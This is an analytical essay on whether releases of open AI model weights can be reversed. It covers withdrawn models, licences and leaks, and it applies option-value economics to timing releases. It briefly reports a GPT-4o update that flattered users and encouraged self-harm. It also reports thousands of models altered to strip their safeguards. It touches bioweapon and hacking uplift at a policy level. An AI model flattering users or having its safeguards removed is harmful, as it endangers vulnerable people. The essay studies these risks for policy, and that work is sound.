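Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that a team of its researchers in China published in April 2024. It withdrew the model within hours. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* puts the announcement on Monday 15 April, while Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that gives Tuesday, possibly because of the time difference. Microsoft required every model to have its Deployment Safety Board's approval before publication. The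 team apologised on 16 April because it had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. Android Authority reported that the team had not released a model for months and did not know the new process.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that within a few hours, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put the model on its servers just as Microsoft was withdrawing it. OctoAI left it there, ran the toxicity test that Microsoft had missed, and published the result, in which it had a commercial interest.

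The withdrawal probably wouldn't have prevented much harm even if it had worked. The largest WizardLM-2 model was made by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Anyone who wanted a capable model without Microsoft's approval could download Mixtral. The case is better evidence about how fast copies spread than about what a dangerous copy would do.

Deleting the official version also creates a small new problem, because users who still want the model have to trust a stranger's upload, which somebody may have altered by accident or on purpose. Ten days after the withdrawal, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed places where people could still find the team's models, with a warning that nobody had checked the copies against the originals.

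### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written descriptions, in October 2022. Another company, Stability AI, had paid for the computing power. Almost immediately, Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and Stability soon reversed its request, as julien-c recorded on behalf of Hugging Face in *Legal issue(s)*.

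Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* then stayed on Hugging Face for about 22 months. During that time, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train it, and offenders were using open image models to make more. In late August 2024, after two safety researchers had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, the model disappeared from the site. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) gives their account and treats the removal as a triumph. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred the researchers to Runway, which did not answer. Runway presumably deleted it, but its reason is unknown.

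People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the preceding month. It remained available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of models that people had made by modifying it. By 7 September, Hugging Face itself hosted an unofficial mirror. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for this mirror in April 2025 (on its *SD v1.5* page) and 2.36 million that November. Because the figure fell, it must count recent downloads rather than all downloads to date.

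The removal probably explains only part of the decline. The model was getting old, other mirrors existed, and download counts include automated requests. Much of the disruption seems to have affected ordinary users whose programs relied on the old address. In September 2024, CaioXapelaum proposed replacing the dead address in the instructions for another image model (*Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*). The following July, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked how to get access again, and another user pointed to the mirror.

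A developer cannot count on a safer version of a model displacing an earlier one. In the 2022 dispute, a commenter in the julien-c thread predicted that adding restrictions to later versions would mainly persuade people not to upgrade. Stability did release later versions trained on filtered data, yet version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in August 2024. This doesn't prove the commenter right, because users had other reasons to stay with version 1.5, such as its modest hardware requirements and large stock of add-ons.

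There is still a good reason for such removals, even though they do not recover copies that people have already downloaded. A company may not want to distribute a model trained on images of abuse, whether or not its refusal reduces the number of people using it.

### A voice model in 2025

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into long recordings of natural-sounding speech with up to four speakers. It published the weights of the largest version the next day. On 4 September it deleted that version from Hugging Face and took down the project's GitHub page. The company explained in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", without saying what they had done.

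The largest version had been public for nine days. Someone had copied the code about two days before the deletion, and PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that backups of the code and weights were online the same day. Microsoft restored the GitHub page on 5 September without the speech-generation code, and the page still links to a smaller version of the weights. Microsoft seems to have been trying to make misuse harder rather than to recall the model fully. It said at the time that it would keep the project disabled until it was confident that such misuse was "no longer possible", which it could never ensure for the copies other people already had.

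In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model.

WizardLM-2 was available for hours, VibeVoice's largest version for nine days and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for nearly two years, and copies of all three survived. But many people wanted these models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and most of them probably have few users, so a developer who quickly deletes an obscure one may remove the only copy. Fast withdrawal is therefore still worth trying, though it is least likely to work for models impressive enough to cause concern.

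### Why searching for the file fails

Even a platform that wants to help has difficulty finding every version of a model. The easiest way to look for a known file is by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one weight out of a billion gives a completely different hash, although the model will behave just as before.

Users often change the files for innocent reasons. They save space by storing each weight less precisely, for example as 0.37 instead of 0.3718. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an exact copy of the original and a version that stores each weight in 16 bits. The 16-bit version has a different hash but makes practically the same pictures. Another user converted the mirror's files for a different software library and checked that the numbers still matched, according to the model's page on Hugging Face.

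Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Some people publish only the changes, in a small file that contains none of the original weights and works only when combined with them. Merging averages the weights of two or more related models, so the result matches none of them. All of these methods can preserve most of the original model's abilities. Users can also remove safeguards in the process. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method of removing them, up from about 600 in 2024.

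A platform could compare the weights themselves instead of their hashes. A compressed or lightly fine-tuned model should resemble its parent closely enough to detect, and uploaders who want downloads will often name the parent anyway. This would catch far more copies than a search for identical files, but it would take more computation. It would also become less reliable after heavy merging or retraining, and it would miss copies on private hard disks or in unchecked torrents. Casper and colleagues still list tracing where models come from and how people use them among the field's open problems.

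Comparing weights would also fail to detect a new model trained to imitate the old one's answers. Under the Stable Diffusion licence, such a model is a derivative, even though the two may share no weights.

### What a licence can do

Developers often rely on a licence to set the legal terms for using a model, but the licence may leave them unable to withdraw permission after publication. The Stable Diffusion licence grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission to anyone who follows its terms. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which is very permissive and has no clause for withdrawing permission. The operator of the 2026 mirror at Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* maintains that this licence still covers the deleted weights. Deleting the official copy ends Microsoft's distribution of the model but does not by itself make the mirror illegal.

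A stricter licence only helps against people whom the developer can identify and sue. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. Meta had little prospect of stopping them through an American court. Nor can it enforce the licence against somebody running a model at home, because it has no way to know about it.

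Licences work much better on identifiable organisations with something to lose. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reported that the open-source project Heretic removed Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled after receiving a legal notice from Meta in 2026. A bank's lawyers will usually refuse to let it run a model without a valid licence. Criminals are unlikely to be deterred by the lack of one, so revoking a licence would mostly drive away the users who worried the developer least.

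### Leak, theft and decision

Only some of these models were published deliberately. Runway chose to release Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Microsoft's researchers chose to release WizardLM-2 but skipped a check that was supposed to come first. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to many people outside the company but never decided to make them public.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta in a June 2023 letter that the leak had been predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the model, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. The number of recipients greatly affects the risk of a leak. If 1,000 people receive a file and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%, even though nearly every recipient is trustworthy. A developer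 who sends weights to that many people should assume that the weights will become public, and should decide beforehand whether that would be acceptable.

Theft differs because the developer has not agreed to give the weights to anyone. The defence is better security, since rules about when to publish do nothing to prevent theft. A thief may also have good reasons to keep the weights private. A spy agency would gain little by posting a stolen model online, so there might be only one illicit copy, held by someone with the skill to use it. Takedown notices would be useless without a public copy to remove, and the developer might not even know about the theft.

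## Whether having the information is enough to use it

Copies of leaked information usually survive, but a copy is dangerous only if someone who has it can use it. This is the best reason to think diffusion, the spread of a capability to more people, is less final than it looks. Building a bomb, growing a virus and running a very large model all take skill, materials or machines that do not spread with a file. A government that cannot recall the file may still be able to keep these resources scarce.

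*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions mathematically and treats getting a model's weights and using them effectively as separate events. If someone can pursue several prerequisites at once, they are ready when the slowest one is done. Suppose a group can download a model today, rent computers next week and train a competent virologist in three years. The group is three years from being able to make a virus, and publishing the weights a year later would not delay it. Later publication could delay the group if it needs the model before the training can start, or if the model makes the training faster.

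### Skills that die with the people who have them

In 1995 the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from written instructions, as they learn to ride a bicycle. Textbooks of nuclear physics will outlast any disarmament treaty, but the skill of making a bomb disappears if the people who have it die without training successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country would have to reinvent much of that skill.

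Their best evidence is that the experts badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six theorists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that countries that tried to copy the result also found it hard. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and took five years. American officials believed that Pakistan received a complete, tested design from China and then needed several years to master it. Weapons designers told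 the two sociologists that a newcomer takes five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and failed.

The copying times are weaker evidence than they look. Each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India also all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the craft is so hard to acquire. The designers had a reason to insist that computers could not replace their judgment, because they were defending nuclear testing against a proposed ban. A terrorist group would not need a device that fits on a missile, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude one reasonably quickly.

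Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on the idea by asking how states could dismantle the whole system behind the weapons, including its skills and institutions. That might work for bombs, if every nuclear state agreed to it. It is much harder to see how it would work for AI, because model weights, unlike a weapons designer's knowledge, are not lost through forgetting or death. The GLM-5.2 file will work as well in 2060 as it does now, provided somebody keeps a computer that can run it.

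### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had already tested part of this argument by trying to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design them from public information. In May 1964 it gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years.

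The Nth Country Experiment produced a workable bomb design, as far as outsiders can tell. The National Security Archive (2025) published a State Department notice that described the design as workable. Dobson recalled that Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told him and his colleagues it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious, because censors have removed so much of the report that outsiders cannot check the result. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the report as an official study concluding that essentially no secrets were left in bomb design.

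This counts against the claim that designers have to learn from other designers. The three physicists could communicate with the laboratory's experts only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. They also chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner.

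But they were hardly typical. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Livermore's senior staff did some of their calculations and stood in for the teams that would have run their experiments. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known. Even so, the project took nearly three years instead of the planned one, and the physicists admitted that they had repeatedly underestimated how long it would take.

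Above all, they didn't build anything. The report estimated that a plutonium plant would cost $60 million at 1960s prices, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees. The experiment is therefore good evidence that able people can recreate design knowledge in a few years, but it provides almost no evidence about manufacturing.

### Biological weapons programmes that failed

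Past state and terrorist biological weapons programmes usually achieved much less than their money and scientific talent would suggest, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Biological weapons look easier to make because germs reproduce and most of the equipment is ordinary, but living organisms behave unpredictably, and teams develop the skill of handling them over years of working together. Weapons programmes tend to break up these teams, because secrecy stops colleagues from talking to each other and frightened managers hide failures. Even the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, had trouble getting one facility to reproduce another's work.

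The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and few scruples. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo and killed nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult's chemists were more successful, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

These failures are reassuring about outsiders and badly run organisations, but less so about a single expert. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was one scientist at an army laboratory, who did not need an organisation because he already had the skill and the material. Many thousands of people have advanced training in microbiology, and presumably nearly all of them refrain from such attacks because they do not want to kill anyone. The failures are also less reassuring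 because the studied programmes ended before anyone could ask an AI model why an experiment had gone wrong.

### What it takes to run a very large model

The obvious obstacle for someone with a model file is hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word, but a computer has to keep all of them in memory. That takes about 1.4 terabytes, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out processors. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. If each rented for $5 an hour, 64 would cost about $2.8 million a year.

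That advice is for a company serving many customers at once, and a single patient user can manage with less. Dell's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 lists a Dell server as compatible, although Thunder Compute says no single server can hold the model. The eight Nvidia B300 chips in such a server have more than 2 terabytes of memory in total. It costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which most hobbyists can't afford but a successful criminal gang could.

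Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model. InfoQ (2025) reported that in November 2025 the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion weights, on two Apple desktop computers. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for conversation but would take more than 18 hours to produce a million tokens. Compression may help less with Kimi K3, because Moonshot already publishes it in a compact 4-bit format. Even the versions that users have compressed further need several data-centre chips.

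Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published imitations of its R1 model, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion weights and could run on a laptop. A small model loses much of the original's ability, but what remains may be enough for an attacker.

### What an attempted attack costs

Most people will pay a company that already has the chips. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated what this costs for hacking. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models try to break through simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models. The estimates for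 two open models were $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These are advertised prices from each model's own developer. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so it warns that real computing costs may vary. The prices are also per attempt, so a low price is of little use if the attempt fails. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the 32-step network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

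A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This selects for easier tasks, so it may make the cheaper models look better than they would on harder work. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones, because the attacker began with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

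Still, even if a real attack needed 100 attempts with GLM-5.2, the computing would cost about $4,600 at AISI's price, which is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. Skill also matters less in hacking, because the model runs the commands itself. The argument that attackers lack the necessary skills and materials is therefore weakest for hacking.

### Whether AI can teach laboratory skills

In biology, a person still has to do the work by hand. The question is whether AI can teach that person what used to take years to learn by working beside an experienced colleague.

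*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody could ask a person for help. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

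So few people finished that this result cannot rule out a real benefit from AI. On one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling but excludes a fivefold increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

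The result surprised people who had been following test scores. One of the trial's organisers recalls in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Tacit knowledge seemed the natural explanation for the gap between the test scores and the trial result.

It was only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them. Someone who follows bad instructions will fail even with good practical skills. Models from 2026 got these recommendations right, so the same trial might well have a different result today.

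The result might also differ with other participants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. It also cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the participants did all of that work on a computer.

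There is little newer evidence from laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because it was small, had one large outlier and included no laboratory work. The company is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

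Professional scientists report a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less from it in the laboratory. An experienced colleague helps partly by looking at a messy result and saying what went wrong, and developers are now working directly on this ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 such problems. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than an earlier model but still had weaknesses.

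Better help in the laboratory would raise the risk of an outbreak by less than it improved laboratory work. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected that people would still need materials, motive and luck.

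### Controls that survive a release

Governments can still control some of the other things an attacker needs. There are three main candidates for the chokepoints that Khawam recommends.

The first is chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions cannot stop a small group from running an open model, because it needs only a few chips and can rent or smuggle them. They can make it expensive to run thousands of copies at once or to train the model further, so they mainly limit governments and large companies. Chips also wear out, so buyers have to keep going back to the supplier. But as compression improves and hardware gets cheaper, a given restriction can prevent less.

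Companies that host models or rent out computers can stop more people. A host can supervise an open model on its own servers much as Anthropic supervises Fable 5. A company that rents out bare machines usually sees less of what its customers do, but it knows who is paying and for how many chips. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Such checks would probably catch large or careless users. But a hacker who spends $46 on a run looks like any other programmer, and one who owns a server or rents one in a country without such rules avoids the checks.

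When a weapon is a physical object, the best place to stop its spread is at the suppliers of its materials. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a test site. A file supplies none of these. The National Security Archive still regards access to enriched uranium or plutonium as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

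Biology has a weaker equivalent. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. This can stop a novice who needs to buy a virus's genetic material, but not someone who already has a sample of the virus. These checks may get easier to evade, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tests of evading them. Automated laboratories could become another place to check customers. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes an OpenAI model designing experiments that robots at Ginkgo Bioworks carry out. Robots like these could do the lab work for a novice, but the novice would have to get past the robots' owners.

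Hacking has no equivalent supplier. Someone with the weights and a suitable computer needs only an internet connection, so the last place to stop an attack is the target's own network.

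## The case for waiting before an irreversible choice

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually can't tell how well society's defences against it will hold. Company networks may withstand attacks that use the model, or attackers may use it to break into the systems of hospitals that have not updated their software in years. If the answer will be clearer in a year, the developer has a reason to wait, because it can still publish then but can't recall weights it has already published. In the 1970s, economists studying what to do with forests and wild land worked out how strong this reason is.

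### Forests and roads

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. All three concluded that the usual way of weighing costs and benefits favours irreversible projects too much.

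The usual way to evaluate a project is to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and approve the project if the total is positive. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational but says that generations of analysts, himself included, did it. Using an average leaves out the chance to respond to new information. A government that has kept a forest can still build a road there if people turn out not to care much about the trees, but one that has already cut them down can't act on learning that people cared a great deal.

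Keeping a choice open until one knows more has a value of its own, called option value. Taking this value into account shifts decisions towards waiting, which is known as the irreversibility effect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for option value to exist: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more. The effect does not require a dislike of risk, since it appears even for people who care only about the average result.

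In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes waiting before an irreversible choice as giving something up to stay flexible while new information comes in. The sacrifice can be greater than the flexibility is worth.

### A worked example

Suppose publishing a model brings society a benefit of 1 in each of two years. There is a 10% chance that the defences are inadequate, in which case the release also causes a loss of 15 in the second year. The developer can publish now, or spend the first year finding out whether the defences are adequate and publish only if they are. For comparison, imagine a release that the developer could fully recall before the second year began.

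| Choice | Defences adequate (90%) | Defences inadequate (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 | −13 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Publish now, recall if unsafe | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

Publishing now is worth 0.5 on average, so a developer using the usual calculation would publish. Waiting is better, even though it gives up all of the first year's benefit, because the developer avoids the loss entirely. A recallable release is worth 1 more than waiting, so a developer who could make one would have no reason to wait. That difference is the value society loses in this example because the release is irreversible.

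If the loss is *L*, publishing now is better than waiting only when *L* is below 11. Publishing now is worth 2 − 0.1*L*, while waiting is worth 0.9 whatever *L* is. Comparing what waiting gives up with what it saves leads to the same threshold, because waiting gives up a certain benefit of 1 and, one time in ten, saves *L* − 1. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for businesses, which should go ahead with a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

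The threshold rises quickly as the danger becomes less likely. With a 1% chance of inadequate defences, the loss would have to be above 101 to justify waiting. Roughly, waiting a year is worthwhile if the average loss (the chance times the size) is slightly more than the benefit of having the model for that year.

A developer who ignored the chance to learn would publish now whenever the loss was below 20, because 2 − 0.1*L* is then positive. So counting option value changes the first-year decision only for losses between 11 and 20. Above 20, a developer would not publish in the first year either way. But one who ignored the chance to learn would never publish, whereas one who waits and learns still gets 0.9 on average. For losses this large, option value is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, although it is usually an argument against hasty release.

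A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. Suppose the loss is only 8. Publishing now is then worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the overall advantage of waiting is −0.3. Option value is still positive, because a developer who waited without learning anything would get only 0.2, and learning adds 0.7. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist for confusing option value, which can't be negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that going ahead at once might be right. Someone who shows that a release is irreversible has shown that delay has some value, but still has to compare that value with what would be lost by delaying.

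All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The example is mainly useful for seeing which assumptions the case for waiting depends on.

### What a year of waiting can teach

The example assumes that a year of waiting settles the question. As Fisher stresses, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If the developer knows no more in the second year than in the first, publishing then is worth −0.5, so the developer would never publish and would get 0, which is less than the 0.5 from publishing now. When the answer might not arrive in time, waiting is better only if the chance of its arriving is above 56%.

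Waiting for test results can be worse than deciding without them if the tests are unreliable. Suppose the developer's tests always pass a safe model but sometimes pass a dangerous one too. Waiting is better only if the tests catch at least 71% of dangerous models, because each time they miss one, society goes a year without the model's benefits and suffers the loss anyway. It is hard to say whether current tests are that good. Even the 2025 laboratory trial with novices could not rule out that AI gave them real help.

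Some things may also be impossible to learn without publishing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where drilling some wells is probably the only way to find out whether a field is worth developing. If information comes only from going ahead, the case for doing at least part of the project is stronger. They thought such cases were uncommon in environmental decisions, because people can usually study what a forest is worth without cutting any of it down.

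AI seems to be somewhere in between. Researchers could run the laboratory trial on closed models, but a developer can't imitate everything that outsiders will do. In the Hear This Idea episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, the hosts observe that developers put little effort into testing a model before release compared with what millions of people do with it afterwards. Seger, their guest and the director of technology policy at the British think tank Demos, expects that some developer will one day follow every release standard and then find that its model has a capability nobody knew how to test for.

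Fisher and Hanemann add that the right decision depends on how much one has to develop in order to learn. If a company can learn everything from a few wells, it should drill only those and stop. Weights can't be released in small steps like this, since publishing them to a few people on the open internet amounts to publishing them to everyone. A hosted model is the closest equivalent to an exploratory well, because many people can use and attack it while the provider can still turn it off. Society also gives up less by waiting if it has a hosted model in the meantime. If a hosted version provides half of the benefit in the first year, and people learn as much from it as the example assumes, waiting is worth 1.4 instead of 0.9.

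Developers learn less from a hosted model about what people could do by retraining the weights. Carnegie Council's podcast interview with Seger mentions a partial remedy, in which customers fine-tune a model through the provider's servers without receiving the weights. The developer can then see what customers make, though those with the worst intentions will presumably avoid a service where they can be watched.

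### Partial recall and impatient rivals

Seger also thinks people overstate how irreversible a release is. She argues that if the main platforms take a model down, it becomes very hard to find for nearly everyone who just wants to make fake nude images or harass a politician. The survival of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests she's too optimistic about popular models. But even a partial recall can change the decision. In the example, if a takedown at the start of the second year prevented more than a third of the loss, publishing now would be better than waiting. This could be true of harms caused by many casual users. Seger makes an exception for a highly motivated person who wants to do something extremely bad, and the original calculation still applies to that kind of harm.

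The example also leaves out other developers. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a rival publishes an equivalent model just before the second year, without waiting to learn whether it's safe. Society then gets the second year's benefit but takes the 10% risk, for an expected value of −0.5. If the rival holds back, waiting is worth 0.9, so its average value is 0.9 − 1.4*q*. This is less than the 0.5 from publishing now once *q* is above about 0.29. So a developer who thinks there is a one in three chance of being overtaken should publish now, even though it would have learned by waiting whether the model was safe.

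How soon rivals catch up is an empirical question, but the threshold also depends on when in the year they publish. The figure of 0.29 applies if the rival publishes at the very end of the year, so that society goes without the model for the whole year and still faces the danger. If the rival publishes halfway through the year, society gets half of the first year's benefit and the threshold rises to about 0.44. If the rival will publish tomorrow, society loses nothing when the first developer waits, but the developer may lose a great deal because the rival gets the customers and the credit. This difference matters when a company argues that it has to publish because someone else is about to.

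A developer can reduce the risk that rivals pose to waiting by using the year to improve the defences as well as to study them. Suppose it gives defenders early access, and this halves the chance that the defences are inadequate, from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then better unless the chance of being overtaken is above about 64%. Repairs to a network still protect it if a rival publishes first, when knowing more about the danger would do little good.

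### When better information favours boldness

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the more someone expects to learn, the more cautious they should be about an irreversible all-or-nothing choice, but that this does not always hold when they are choosing how much to do.

When an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, better information can help only someone who hasn't yet made it, so anyone who would wait when expecting poor information would also wait when expecting good information. The same holds in one of Epstein's examples of a choice of degree, in which a planner decides how much farmland to turn into roads. Expecting better information leads the planner to pave less now, but only if that information might change the planner's next decision.

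Epstein's surprising result is that people who expect better information may save either more or less. In the model, a person has a fixed amount of money to spend over three periods and doesn't know what return their later investment will earn. Expecting to learn the return soon has two opposing effects. Spending is irreversible, so the person has a reason to spend less now and keep more money available to invest. But they will also manage their savings better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. People who are willing to shift their spending between periods save more when they expect better information, and those who strongly want to keep it steady save less. In an intermediate case, the information doesn't change how much they save. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm deciding how much equipment to order.

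Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) found in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it can still fail when people are unwilling to shift consumption over time.

Publishing a particular set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's exception does not help someone who wants to publish them today. But many AI policy choices are matters of degree, such as how capable a model to publish or how much to spend on defences this year. A government that expects to know by next summer which defences it needs might reasonably spend less on them now. A developer that is confident it will hear about trouble early, and that defenders will respond quickly, might publish a more capable model. Both would be taking more risk because they expect to learn more, which is sensible only if the information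 arrives in time to use it.

### The open letter and the second one-way door

The only drawback of waiting considered so far is the lost year. Many defenders of open weights think withholding models also does lasting damage, because it gives control of AI to a few companies, which may keep it.

This argument became a public campaign in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed people in Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 organisations had signed by 3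 August, including Nvidia, Meta and Google, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

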